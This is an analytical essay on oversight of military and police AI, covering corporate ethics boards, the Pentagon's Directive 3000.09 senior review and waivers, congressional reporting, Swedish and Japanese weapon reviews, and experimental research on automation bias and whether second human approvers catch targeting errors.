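Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Others objected to including a drone company's chief executive. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

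The council failed before anyone could test its advice, so it shows little about what outside review can achieve, except that people may refuse to accept a board if they distrust whoever chose its members. A year earlier, Google's employees had achieved more on military AI. They had no formal role in deciding whether the company renewed its Project Maven contract, but it needed their labour. Thousands of them protested against the work, and in June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract.

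Axon's board lasted much longer and examined real products. In 2019 it advised that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras and raised concerns about its unequal accuracy across racial groups. Axon agreed not to sell the technology for body cameras, although the board's members were outsiders and their advice was not binding. This is a stronger result than any of the defence boards can show.

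The relationship between Axon and its ethics board broke down over drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022, after about a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial. A gunman then killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, on 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. This plan was larger than the one the board had rejected, which was for drones under police control.

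Board members objected publicly, and on 5 June Smith paused the project. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned the next day. Smith had already announced the pause, so the resignations cannot have caused it. The members' earlier objections may have helped, but other people had also criticised the idea, and a company may drop a plan because customers dislike it. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council.

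Even the success over facial recognition did not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could match faces against a watch list. Accuracy had improved since 2019, so Axon could argue that the original objection had weakened, but the board that might have tested this argument no longer existed in its original form. Axon's history suggests that an organisation can follow an independent board for years and still set it aside when its leaders feel an urgent need to act, a situation armed forces face much more often than companies do.

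A defence adviser would also find it harder to resign as Axon's board members did. Those members could tell the public what they had recommended and how the company had responded. The British panel's terms barred members from disclosing its discussions, and a member who had seen classified material could commit a crime by explaining why they resigned.

### A committee that reviews individual algorithms

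The data ethics committee for West Midlands Police deals with decisions closer to those involved in targeting. Since 2019 it has reviewed algorithms the force wants to develop or use, including software that estimates which people are likely to commit serious crimes. The region's elected police commissioner and its chief constable appoint the members. The committee can advise the force to go ahead with a proposal, change it or abandon it, and the chief constable makes the decision.

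One early proposal used records of past offenders to predict which of them would go on to commit more harmful crimes. Committee members questioned its benefits and the risks of relying on police data, and asked for more information. Because the committee publishes its papers, newspapers could report these objections while the force was still developing the model, without waiting for a freedom of information request.

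Those published papers also exposed a more serious problem in 2020. Developers of a tool to predict gun and knife violence had found a coding error in how they prepared its data. Correcting it showed that the tool was much less accurate than they had believed, and the police abandoned it in that form before using it in operations. The developers found the error themselves, but the committee made them explain it to people outside the force and let the public see the explanation.

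Marion Oswald, a law professor who chaired the committee, drew on its work in a 2022 paper to argue that trustworthy police AI needs clear law and policy, scientific and ethical standards, and people who are accountable at every level. A committee can apply standards to a proposal, but it cannot provide the law, policy or accountability by itself. Oswald was assessing a model she had helped to run, so her paper is better evidence of how the committee worked than of whether it improved the force's decisions.

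Police work suits committee review better than war does. A police force can wait some months for an analytical tool, its past records offer some test of accuracy, and courts may later examine how officers used the result. A defence board would have to assess software that an enemy will try to deceive. Some of the method would still transfer, because a defence ministry could give reviewers a specific proposal with its error rates rather than another draft of general principles.

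### Influence that leaves no record

The British panel may have done more than its published papers show, because some of the most useful advice may never appear in any minutes. A project team that expects difficult questions might remove a dangerous feature before the board sees it, or a member might warn an official informally. Ministries could also keep a board's greatest success secret, because saying that it had stopped a weapon would disclose the weapon's existence.

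The same gaps could hide failure, because officials redacted much of the discussion of how to implement the principles in 2022 and 2023. The public cannot tell which objections officials rejected, or whether anyone consulted the panel before ministers began debating, in May 2026, whether forces should be able to attack without human approval. Most accounts of the panel's influence come from the ministry, which has an interest in seeming to have listened, or from Drone Wars UK, which opposes military AI.

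Even full minutes would not prove that a board had changed a decision. The Pentagon had asked for principles, so it might have written similar ones without the Defense Innovation Board. France had rejected killer robots before its committee did. Axon's decision on facial recognition is stronger evidence of influence, because the board's advice went against the company's commercial interest and the company publicly changed course after receiving it. There is no comparable public case of a ministry giving up a particular weapon it wanted after a defence board objected. If a weapon needed a body's approval before entering service, that body's influence would be easier to trace, because someone would have to record each approval, refusal or waiver.

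## Senior approval of autonomous weapons in the Pentagon and elsewhere

Since 2012, the Pentagon has required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons. Three officials must approve a weapon before it enters formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. This is the clearest existing example of an additional layer of authorisation for AI in weapons. But all the officials involved work for the department, and the Pentagon has not disclosed whether they have ever refused a weapon.

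The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They require "human judgment" but do not ban any type of weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. The weapon may then select and attack targets by itself.

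### Which weapons need approval

The directive covers armed systems that are autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It can still perform tasks on its own, such as finding and tracking possible targets, ranking the selected ones and timing the shot. A weapon needs no senior approval if it has no mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets.

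Some autonomous weapons are exempt too. Ships, bases and crewed vehicles can use them against incoming missiles and other objects when attacks are too fast or too numerous, provided an operator supervises and can intervene. The Patriot's automatic mode is one example. A similar exemption covers weapons that target equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles, and another covers non-lethal devices, such as jammers, that disable equipment without physical force.

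The 2023 revision widened the exemptions. An operator supervising a defensive weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the weapon. Breaking Defense pointed out that such a weapon might keep firing after the network failed and its supervisor could no longer see what it was doing. Continued firing could save a base whose communications an enemy had jammed, but the weapon might also be malfunctioning. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, worried more about the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, because a robot carrying supplies through enemy territory might fire in self-defense on almost anything, including a crewed tank.

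The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or software that is not itself a weapon system. The software exclusion matters most for current targeting because it exempts decision-support software such as Maven, unless that software is part of a weapon.

### Who approves, and what they must verify

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American military officer, take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. All three must agree at each stage.

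The approvers are senior enough to refuse a general or a programme manager, but they are not independent of the department. One under secretary among them oversees weapons research and another oversees purchasing. The policy and military approvers may take a different view, but they also answer to the defence secretary.

The directive lists what the officials must verify at each stage.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
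|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that controls, training and doctrine allow it in practice |
| Time, area and bystanders | The weapon stays within the commander's limits, and its design accounts for risks to non-targets | No separate item, but the general testing rules cover the limits |
| Failures and hacking | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
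| Testing | There is a plan for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and controls they can understand |
| AI principles | There are plans to follow them | The weapon's use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

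These are sensible questions, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing the chance and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The approvers have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon, and the public does not see their reasons.

A working group supports the senior Pentagon officials who approve autonomous weapons. Its members come from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group can also advise programme staff who are unsure whether they need approval. Every member must be a federal employee or a serving member of the armed forces, so an outside ethicist or engineer could not join.

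The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the approvals can request a waiver, so an under secretary could request one after a colleague refuses approval. The directive does not define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause covers only the senior review, and the duties to test a weapon and conduct a legal review appear in other sections.

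### One invented weapon

Suppose a company offers the Army a set of 12 armed drones called Sandpiper, designed to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers. In "assigned" mode, an operator marks three launchers on recent imagery and the drones attack only those three. In "search" mode, the operator draws a box 10 km on each side and sets a 40-minute limit. The drones then attack any vehicle in the box that matches the launcher's profile.

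If Sandpiper had only its assigned mode, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior approval. Search mode makes it autonomous because, under the directive, a type of vehicle is not a "specific target group". A system with both modes needs approval, and the defensive exemptions do not cover Sandpiper because it searches for targets.

The company might try to avoid the review by removing search mode but letting the drones look for the three assigned launchers if they move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a drone swarm sets out to attack a formation of tanks that someone spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group a person selected. For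 Sandpiper, the answer would determine whether the three officials review the weapon.

If the Army keeps search mode and submits Sandpiper for approval, engineers may already have flown prototypes for years, because the directive does not require senior approval for early research. At the first review, the officials ask how Sandpiper will stay inside its box and what it will do if it cannot. If a weapon cannot keep to its limits, the directive requires it to stop attacking or get further instructions. Sandpiper does not have to stop just because it loses its radio link, since search mode needs no operator after launch.

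Two years later the Army asks to field Sandpiper. In desert trials, it correctly attacked 94 of 100 launchers but hit two water tankers. The directive has no rule for deciding whether two tankers are too many. The officials might refuse, demand a better recognition system, or approve the weapon only for deserts where civilian lorries are rare.

If the Army then wanted to use Sandpiper against fuel convoys in a forest, the new targets and surroundings would probably require both approvals again, but a correction to the map display would not. A retrained recognition model is harder to classify, because the directive requires a new review only if the algorithms differ substantially from those the officials approved. The service decides whether to submit the change, though it can ask the working group for advice.

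Suppose war begins before Sandpiper's final tests. An under secretary asks for a waiver, the deputy secretary grants it on 1 March, and Sandpiper goes into combat that week. Commanders must still obey the law of war in every attack, but no senior department official has verified that the weapon works in that terrain. The Pentagon must notify Congress of the waiver by 31 March.

### Does it stop anything?

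In March 2019, more than six years after the first version took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson disclosed that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that perhaps no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or that the deputy secretary had waived it for any that were.

Developers may also have designed weapons to avoid the review, in which case the directive influenced them without anyone refusing approval. Anduril's Altius drone shows why this is hard to establish. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but an operator makes the final decision to strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Anduril might have chosen this to avoid a review, to reassure customers or because the technology was not reliable enough. The lack of reviews before 2019 could therefore mean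 that the directive discouraged autonomous weapons or that it had no effect.

The department became more secretive after it revised the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that in 2023 officials repeatedly refused to discuss any particular weapon. In August, one senior official said the review process had started but would not elaborate "because it's not unclassified". The official did not say how many weapons were under review or whether any had been approved.

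In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security found no reports that American forces had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also found no direct official statement ruling this out. There is no public tally of approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the review stops a weapon.

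The Pentagon gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason for its silence. Some secrecy is easy to justify, since an enemy could learn from a list of refused weapons which technologies do not work. But the department could still publish yearly totals without naming the weapons, and the 2019 statement did give a total, which was zero. Officials may also want to avoid a political argument about the first approval.

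Experts who assessed the 2023 revision mostly expected it to make approval easier. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer procedure was probably meant to encourage project managers, who now knew what they would have to do. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said the old version had not explained how to start a review. Mary Wareham, who campaigns for a ban, called the directive "not a policy of self-restraint". A clearer procedure could still lead to more weapons being reviewed, particularly if managers had previously neglected the review because they did not know whom to ask.

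### What Congress must be told

Congress has added reporting duties in three recent defence laws. The fiscal 2024 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain the change. The fiscal 2025 law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Since fiscal 2026, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* has also required the defence secretary to report every waiver in writing within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, but the secretary can put details in a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to the annual report on approvals and deployment. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes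 Section 1061 as the latest of several attempts by Congress to find out whether and how the department applies the directive.

The duty to notify the committees makes it harder to hide a waiver from elected representatives. If the deputy secretary waived the review for ten weapons in a year, committee members could ask why the emergency exception had become routine. They could also withhold money from a programme if the explanation did not convince them. But a waiver can take effect without the committees' agreement, and the law does not require them to publish the notice.

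The reporting requirement also covers only formal waivers. A weapon that the Pentagon deems semi-autonomous or defensive needs no senior review, and therefore no waiver. The directive tells the acquisition office to have such decisions documented, so auditors could later ask for the records. If the department also had to report these decisions, Congress could see how many programmes avoid review this way.

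The 30-day rule applies to any successor to Directive 3000.09, so replacing the directive would not end the rule. But a new version could exempt more weapons from review, so that fewer would need waivers. Congress would hear about the change in policy but would not necessarily receive a notice for each weapon that then went without review. The bills that would write the review into law are partly an answer to this weakness.

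### The rewrite due in September

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. No revised version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revised version without releasing it. If it has changed the directive, the 2024 law requires it to tell the defence committees, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

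Without a new text, nobody outside government can tell whether the department has changed the exemptions, the approvers or the grounds for a waiver. The January 2023 version therefore remains the best public guide to the process, though officials may no longer follow it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, feared that a hurried rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy would remove safeguards. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he wrote to Hegseth on 12 June and asked for answers within two weeks. He was concerned about civilians and about American troops, allies and bases abroad. He argued that if an autonomous weapon killed people in a country that hosts US forces, its government might restrict or close the bases. An enemy that understood this could manipulate a poorly tested weapon into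 attacking the wrong target.

Hegseth tends to treat approval steps as delays that help the enemy. Gallego argues that skipping them could also give the enemy an opportunity. That possibility gives commanders a military reason to want the review. How much risk a shorter review would add depends on which tests the department removed, and Gallego could not know that in June.

Just Security asked the Pentagon for a more limited update, to clarify how far a weapon can search for a target group that has moved and how the directive treats AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. In its view, most of the autonomy may in future lie in networks of weapons and software rather than in a single "weapon system". The directive could then require senior approval for one drone but not for the network that directs it.

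### What the government's auditors found

The GAO's October 2026 study examined a broader policy, the department's guidance on responsible AI. A Senate committee had asked for a review of how the Pentagon implements and oversees that guidance. The auditors surveyed 10 parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. They updated their project summaries with information available up to March 2026.

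Despite the misaligned requirements and missing staff, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that all ten organisations surveyed had taken at least one step on governance for their chosen project. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to do so. Setting up a body is easy to report, but it does not show that the body has changed a weapon.

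Most of the responsible-AI posts in the central office were vacant. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. A working council meant to help different parts of the department solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration might have helped them solve problems they faced during the gap.

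The GAO recommended action on the staff shortage and a formal charter for the council. The department agreed with both recommendations, but KJZZ reports that it had implemented neither by 22 October. A separate working group supports the senior review, so the council's missed meetings are not evidence that weapons approvals also stopped.

The study does not establish how often the three officials approve or refuse an autonomous weapon, how long they take, or how many waivers the deputy secretary grants. Its ten projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents and were not a sample of weapons that had gone through senior review.

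Before a weapon is fielded, however, the senior officials must verify that its AI is consistent with the 2022 plan that the GAO found unfinished. The department's chief AI office helps turn its principles into requirements that engineers can test, and has a representative on the working group. If that office lacks staff, the officials may receive general assurances instead of the test results they need.

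In August 2025 the department made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who approve weapons before development. Its head had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, who can waive the review. The new arrangement might make technical advice easier to get, but an AI specialist who objects to a project may now be challenging a superior's programme.

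Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also changed what the department means by responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the strategy called for models free from supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, and made a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. A weapon that meets the department's current definition of responsible AI may therefore not have passed the checks intended under the 2020 principles.

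Congress has ordered a separate assessment for AI models that are not weapons. Basumallik and colleagues report that a Pentagon team must produce a standard assessment method by June 2027 and use it on major systems by January 2028. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. The assessment could cover a widely used targeting tool that Directive 3000.09 does not, but it might not cover a specialised tool with 50 users, even if that tool helped to choose targets for thousands of strikes.

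### Sweden and Japan

Sweden reviews weapons through a standing delegation separate from the team seeking the weapon. The government created it in 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36, and a 2007 ordinance now governs its work. The government appoints the members, who include specialists in law, military affairs, medicine and weapons technology. Agencies must report plans to acquire or modify weapons. If the delegation finds a legal problem, it can call on the agency to change the weapon's design, restrict its use or consider an alternative.

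The delegation has a wider scope than the American senior review because it also reviews weapons that are not autonomous. Sandpiper would need a review even if the company removed search mode. A doctor on the delegation might also ask about injuries that an acquisition official would not think to consider. But the delegation judges whether a weapon is lawful, so it is not a general ethics board. It can call for changes, which is a weaker power than the American officials' right to withhold approval. It is independent of the programme it reviews, but less independent of the government that appoints it.

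Japan's defence ministry introduced its process in June 2025, in guidelines for the research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects by risk, according to how the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects face a legal and policy review, which is meant to exclude unlawful weapons and lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. A technical review then considers matters such as reliability, bias, safety and whether operators understand the system.

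Unlike the American directive, this process combines a prohibition with case-by-case approval. For Sandpiper's search mode, the reviewers would have to decide whether drawing a box and setting a time limit counts as human involvement. If they decided it did not, the project would be prohibited even if it had a good safety record. The American officials could approve the same weapon if they were satisfied with its tests and controls.

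Outside specialists in the Japanese reviews could help engineers find faults early, when a design is still cheap to change. Their independence would depend on whether the ministry, which runs the process, lets them choose what evidence they see and publish their disagreements. The guidelines cover research and development, so they do not give the specialists a say in later strikes.

Investigators cannot tell from the three countries' rules which process finds the most dangerous weapons. They would need to know how many projects each body examined, what it changed, and which faults appeared later in service. The Pentagon could start by publishing the number of weapons its officials have reviewed since 2019.

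## Whether a second approver catches mistakes

Requiring three Pentagon officials to approve an autonomous weapon, or an extra person to approve a strike, makes sense if one approver might notice a problem that another misses. But an error in a file can mislead everyone who reads it, and people sometimes take less care when they know a colleague is also checking. A second approver is worth having only if these two effects are small enough.

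### The arithmetic of repeated checks

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong, perhaps because a family has moved into a house that fighters used to occupy. If a reviewer misses 20% of the wrong targets, 4 get through. If a second reviewer independently misses 20% of those, 0.8 get through on average.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, does a similar calculation for inspectors who each find 70% of faults. Together, two would find 91% and three 97.3%, but only if they worked completely independently, which Cymek says rarely happens in practice.

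Two reviewers of a strike may well look at the same file. If its photograph of the house is a month old, both may approve the attack. This is a shared error, in which several reviewers make the same mistake because they rely on the same faulty information. Machines can fail similarly. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems so that it could survive losing one, but in 1989 an exploding engine disabled all three on the same flight.

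To include shared errors in the calculation, suppose that about half of each reviewer's misses come from flaws in the file that would mislead anyone. Each wrong target has a 10% chance of such a flaw. If there is none, each reviewer still has a separate 10% chance of missing the problem. The chance that both reviewers miss a wrong target is then:

1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.1²) = 0.109

Here 1 − 0.1 is the chance that the file has no such flaw, and 1 − 0.1² is the chance that at least one of the two reviewers then spots the problem. About 2.2 wrong targets pass, nearly three times as many as with independent reviewers. A third reviewer would reduce this only to about 2.0, because rereading the same file cannot reveal what it leaves out.

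Each reviewer may also relax because the other is there, reading less closely and being less likely to look beyond the file. If this doubles both 10% chances to 20%, the chance that both reviewers miss a wrong target becomes 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.2²) = 0.232, and about 4.6 wrong targets pass, more than one careful reviewer would let through alone.

| Who reviews the targets | Chance of missing a wrong target | Wrong targets that pass, out of 20 |
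|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.20 | 4 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Two reviewers, with about half their misses shared | 0.109 | 2.2 |
| Two reviewers who share errors and also relax | 0.232 | 4.6 |

Doubling the chance of a miss is a severe assumption. In this model, two reviewers who share errors still catch more wrong targets than one until each would individually miss about 32% of them. A moderate loss of effort therefore reduces the benefit of a second approver but doesn't eliminate it.

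### Refused targets and lost time

Reviewers also refuse valid targets by mistake. If one reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the 980 valid targets, the force loses 49 of them. If a second reviewer does the same, for unrelated reasons, the total rises to about 96. With independent reviewers, the second one stops about 3 wrong strikes and 47 valid ones, or roughly 15 valid strikes for each wrong one. If the reviewers share half of their misses, the second stops more than 25 valid strikes for each wrong one.

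That may still be a good trade if the refused targets are buildings, since a unit can resubmit them the next day with better evidence.

If all 1,000 targets arrive in one day, a single review team working around the clock has 86 seconds for each. Ten teams could spend about 14 minutes on each target. But if the force creates the second approval by splitting those ten teams into two groups of five, and both groups review every target, each team has about 7 minutes per target. The total review time would not increase, and two hurried checks might replace one careful check.

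### When the AI gives bad advice about a target

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person accepts a wrong output, such as a proposal to strike the wrong house. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something, such as a clinic missing from the software's map, because the software gave no warning. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting software that is right, which is known as algorithm aversion.

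Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested future officers for errors of commission. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which might be wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022.

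The main result is encouraging. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18% for the public after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference, so a second approver might defer to a colleague as readily as to a machine.

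Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but their experiment cannot prove it because the cadets were also much better at the task from the start. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to chance.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about as often as the public. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Judging by the number of trials, the 44% seems to include cases where cadets had agreed with the AI from the start.

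The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an earlier survey experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Their statistical model predicted that people with the least background in AI would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People also switched more often when the task was harder. The advice was right or wrong at random, so switching measures how much it influenced people, not how often it misled them. Still, the results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer trust it more without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

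Participants deferred much more in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

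In the first of two experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In the second, 423 participants did so in 67% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had told participants it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The researchers stress that the task does not model real targeting.

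These participants were not soldiers, which may explain part of the difference from West Point. But the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's confident answer. An approver who sees a name and a confidence score, but not the evidence behind them, is much like Holbrook's participants.

People may express more scepticism when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. Their comments are better evidence of how they understood their own reasoning than of how much the advice influenced them, since people can adopt a machine's suggestion and then find their own reasons for it.

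### Several people, one wrong cue

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, found that a group can be worse than one person at resisting bad advice. Seventeen people used virtual-reality headsets to look for targets from a simulated drone. An AI marked each object red for a target or blue for a non-target as soon as it came into view, and participants had two and a half seconds to respond. The researchers later combined the participants' individual answers into simulated teams of up to eight, which decided by majority vote.

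In poor light, teams of eight were correct 99% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were correct 43% of the time, slightly less than the 47% for teams of two. A majority vote improves on individual judgement when most people are more likely to be right than wrong. Here the wrong colour had made most people more likely to be wrong, so adding voters made a group mistake more likely.

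Across all the trials in poor light, however, teams of eight were right 89% of the time and the average individual 84%. A defence ministry that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that larger teams worked, although they gave no protection when the AI was wrong. Giving more weight to team members who said they felt confident raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes to only 54%.

The study is more useful as a warning about shared error than as a test of an extra strike approval. It had few participants, they never spoke to one another, and their judgments were combined by majority vote, whereas a second approver can normally stop a strike alone. If any participant could have vetoed a target, a wrong one would have passed only when everyone agreed with the AI. That would have caught more of the AI's mistakes than the majority did, but it would also have rejected more valid targets. The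 best individuals were right about 83% of the time even when the AI was wrong, so choosing reviewers carefully might help more than adding reviewers.

An older experiment, reported by Skitka and colleagues (2000) in *Automation bias and errors*, compared real two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight. A computer monitored the instruments and told participants what to do. Skitka's earlier report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in more detail. The participants were 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone. The researchers told them that the instruments were always accurate and that the computer sometimes was not.

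The computer gave six instructions that contradicted the instruments, and participants followed an average of 3.25 of them. It also failed to announce six events, and participants missed an average of 1.85 of them. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure. Telling participants that they must verify the computer's instructions, or displaying the word "verify" beside each one, made no significant difference either. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not help them notice events that the computer had not announced.

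In Skitka's experiment, the co-pilot was less able to catch and stop mistakes than a second approver could be. The co-pilot watched the same screen as the pilot while doing multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The experiment shows that adding a second observer may achieve little, but it did not test a second person who has separate information and can refuse.

In another experiment in the same report, 40 students with the computer's help missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while 40 without it missed 0.18. The students with the computer still performed better overall because it was usually right. This complicates the case for human checking, since software can reduce total mistakes while making people worse at catching those that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors when their software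 is consistently accurate. As targeting software improves, its remaining mistakes may become harder for an approver to catch.

### Trying less hard when someone else is checking

Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort in a team than alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people had to monitor an automated process while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Those who expected the researchers to judge only the team's performance made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when the researchers combined both partners' results, the pair did no better than one person.

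The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pair gained an advantage. A force could apply this by recording what each approver accepted or refused and telling them when they were wrong.

In that experiment, both people monitored at the same time. A strike approval usually comes after someone else has reviewed the target, which is closer to the inspections in Cymek's 2024 study. In each of its two experiments, participants searched images for rare targets. About 20 worked alone and about 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. The images imitated breast X-rays, which two radiologists often read separately.

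In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Cymek found no loss of effort. People in pairs searched for longer than those working alone and found more targets, but also raised more false alarms. In the other experiment, the second inspector could see the marks and spent significantly less time searching. These pairs still found more targets than people working alone, and the second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than the first.

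Cymek therefore supports hiding the first reviewer's conclusion from the second, but does not show that the second check is useless if the conclusion is visible. The case for hiding it also depends on how reliable the first reviewer is. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable colleague had already reviewed it, but not if the colleague was less reliable. A respected targeting officer might unintentionally have the same effect on the next approver.

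People are more likely to miss things they seldom see, which makes all these checks harder. Breast screening, for example, finds only 3 to 5 cancers per 1,000 cases. Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting fake images of weapons into scans. A targeting staff could do something similar with false targets, provided it had a reliable way to remove them before anyone fired.

### Two signatures in a hospital

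Hospitals have much more experience of requiring two people to check a potentially fatal decision. Before some high-risk drugs are given, two nurses must confirm details such as the patient, the medicine and the dose. An older comparison reported in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The error rate was more than a quarter lower with double checks, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically.

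Research since then has not settled the question. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double-checking with a 30% lower risk of missed doses. It also reports that a systematic review found too little evidence to say that double checks produce fewer errors than single ones. Most of the studies in that review did not establish whether the two nurses checked independently, so their results may reflect how hospitals carry out double checks more than what a good one could achieve.

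*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another review, describes how much double-checking varies. The second nurse may work out the dose separately or may only confirm what a colleague has said, and both can leave the same record. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse make proper checking less likely. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check, and fewer than half checked the dose.

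An investigator who found two signatures on a strike approval would similarly not know whether the second officer had studied recent imagery for ten minutes or only asked the first whether everything looked all right. Hospitals also have some advantages that armed forces lack. The patient is usually present and can sometimes answer a question, and nobody deliberately disguises the medicine, as an enemy may disguise a target.

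### From the laboratory to war

Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among trained staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at experiments in which software explained its advice. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Those four had all tested experts on tasks suited to their work. Three of the nine had also done so, and they found only weak effects. Much of the stronger evidence came from online workers who had no stake in the answer and were paid to finish quickly.

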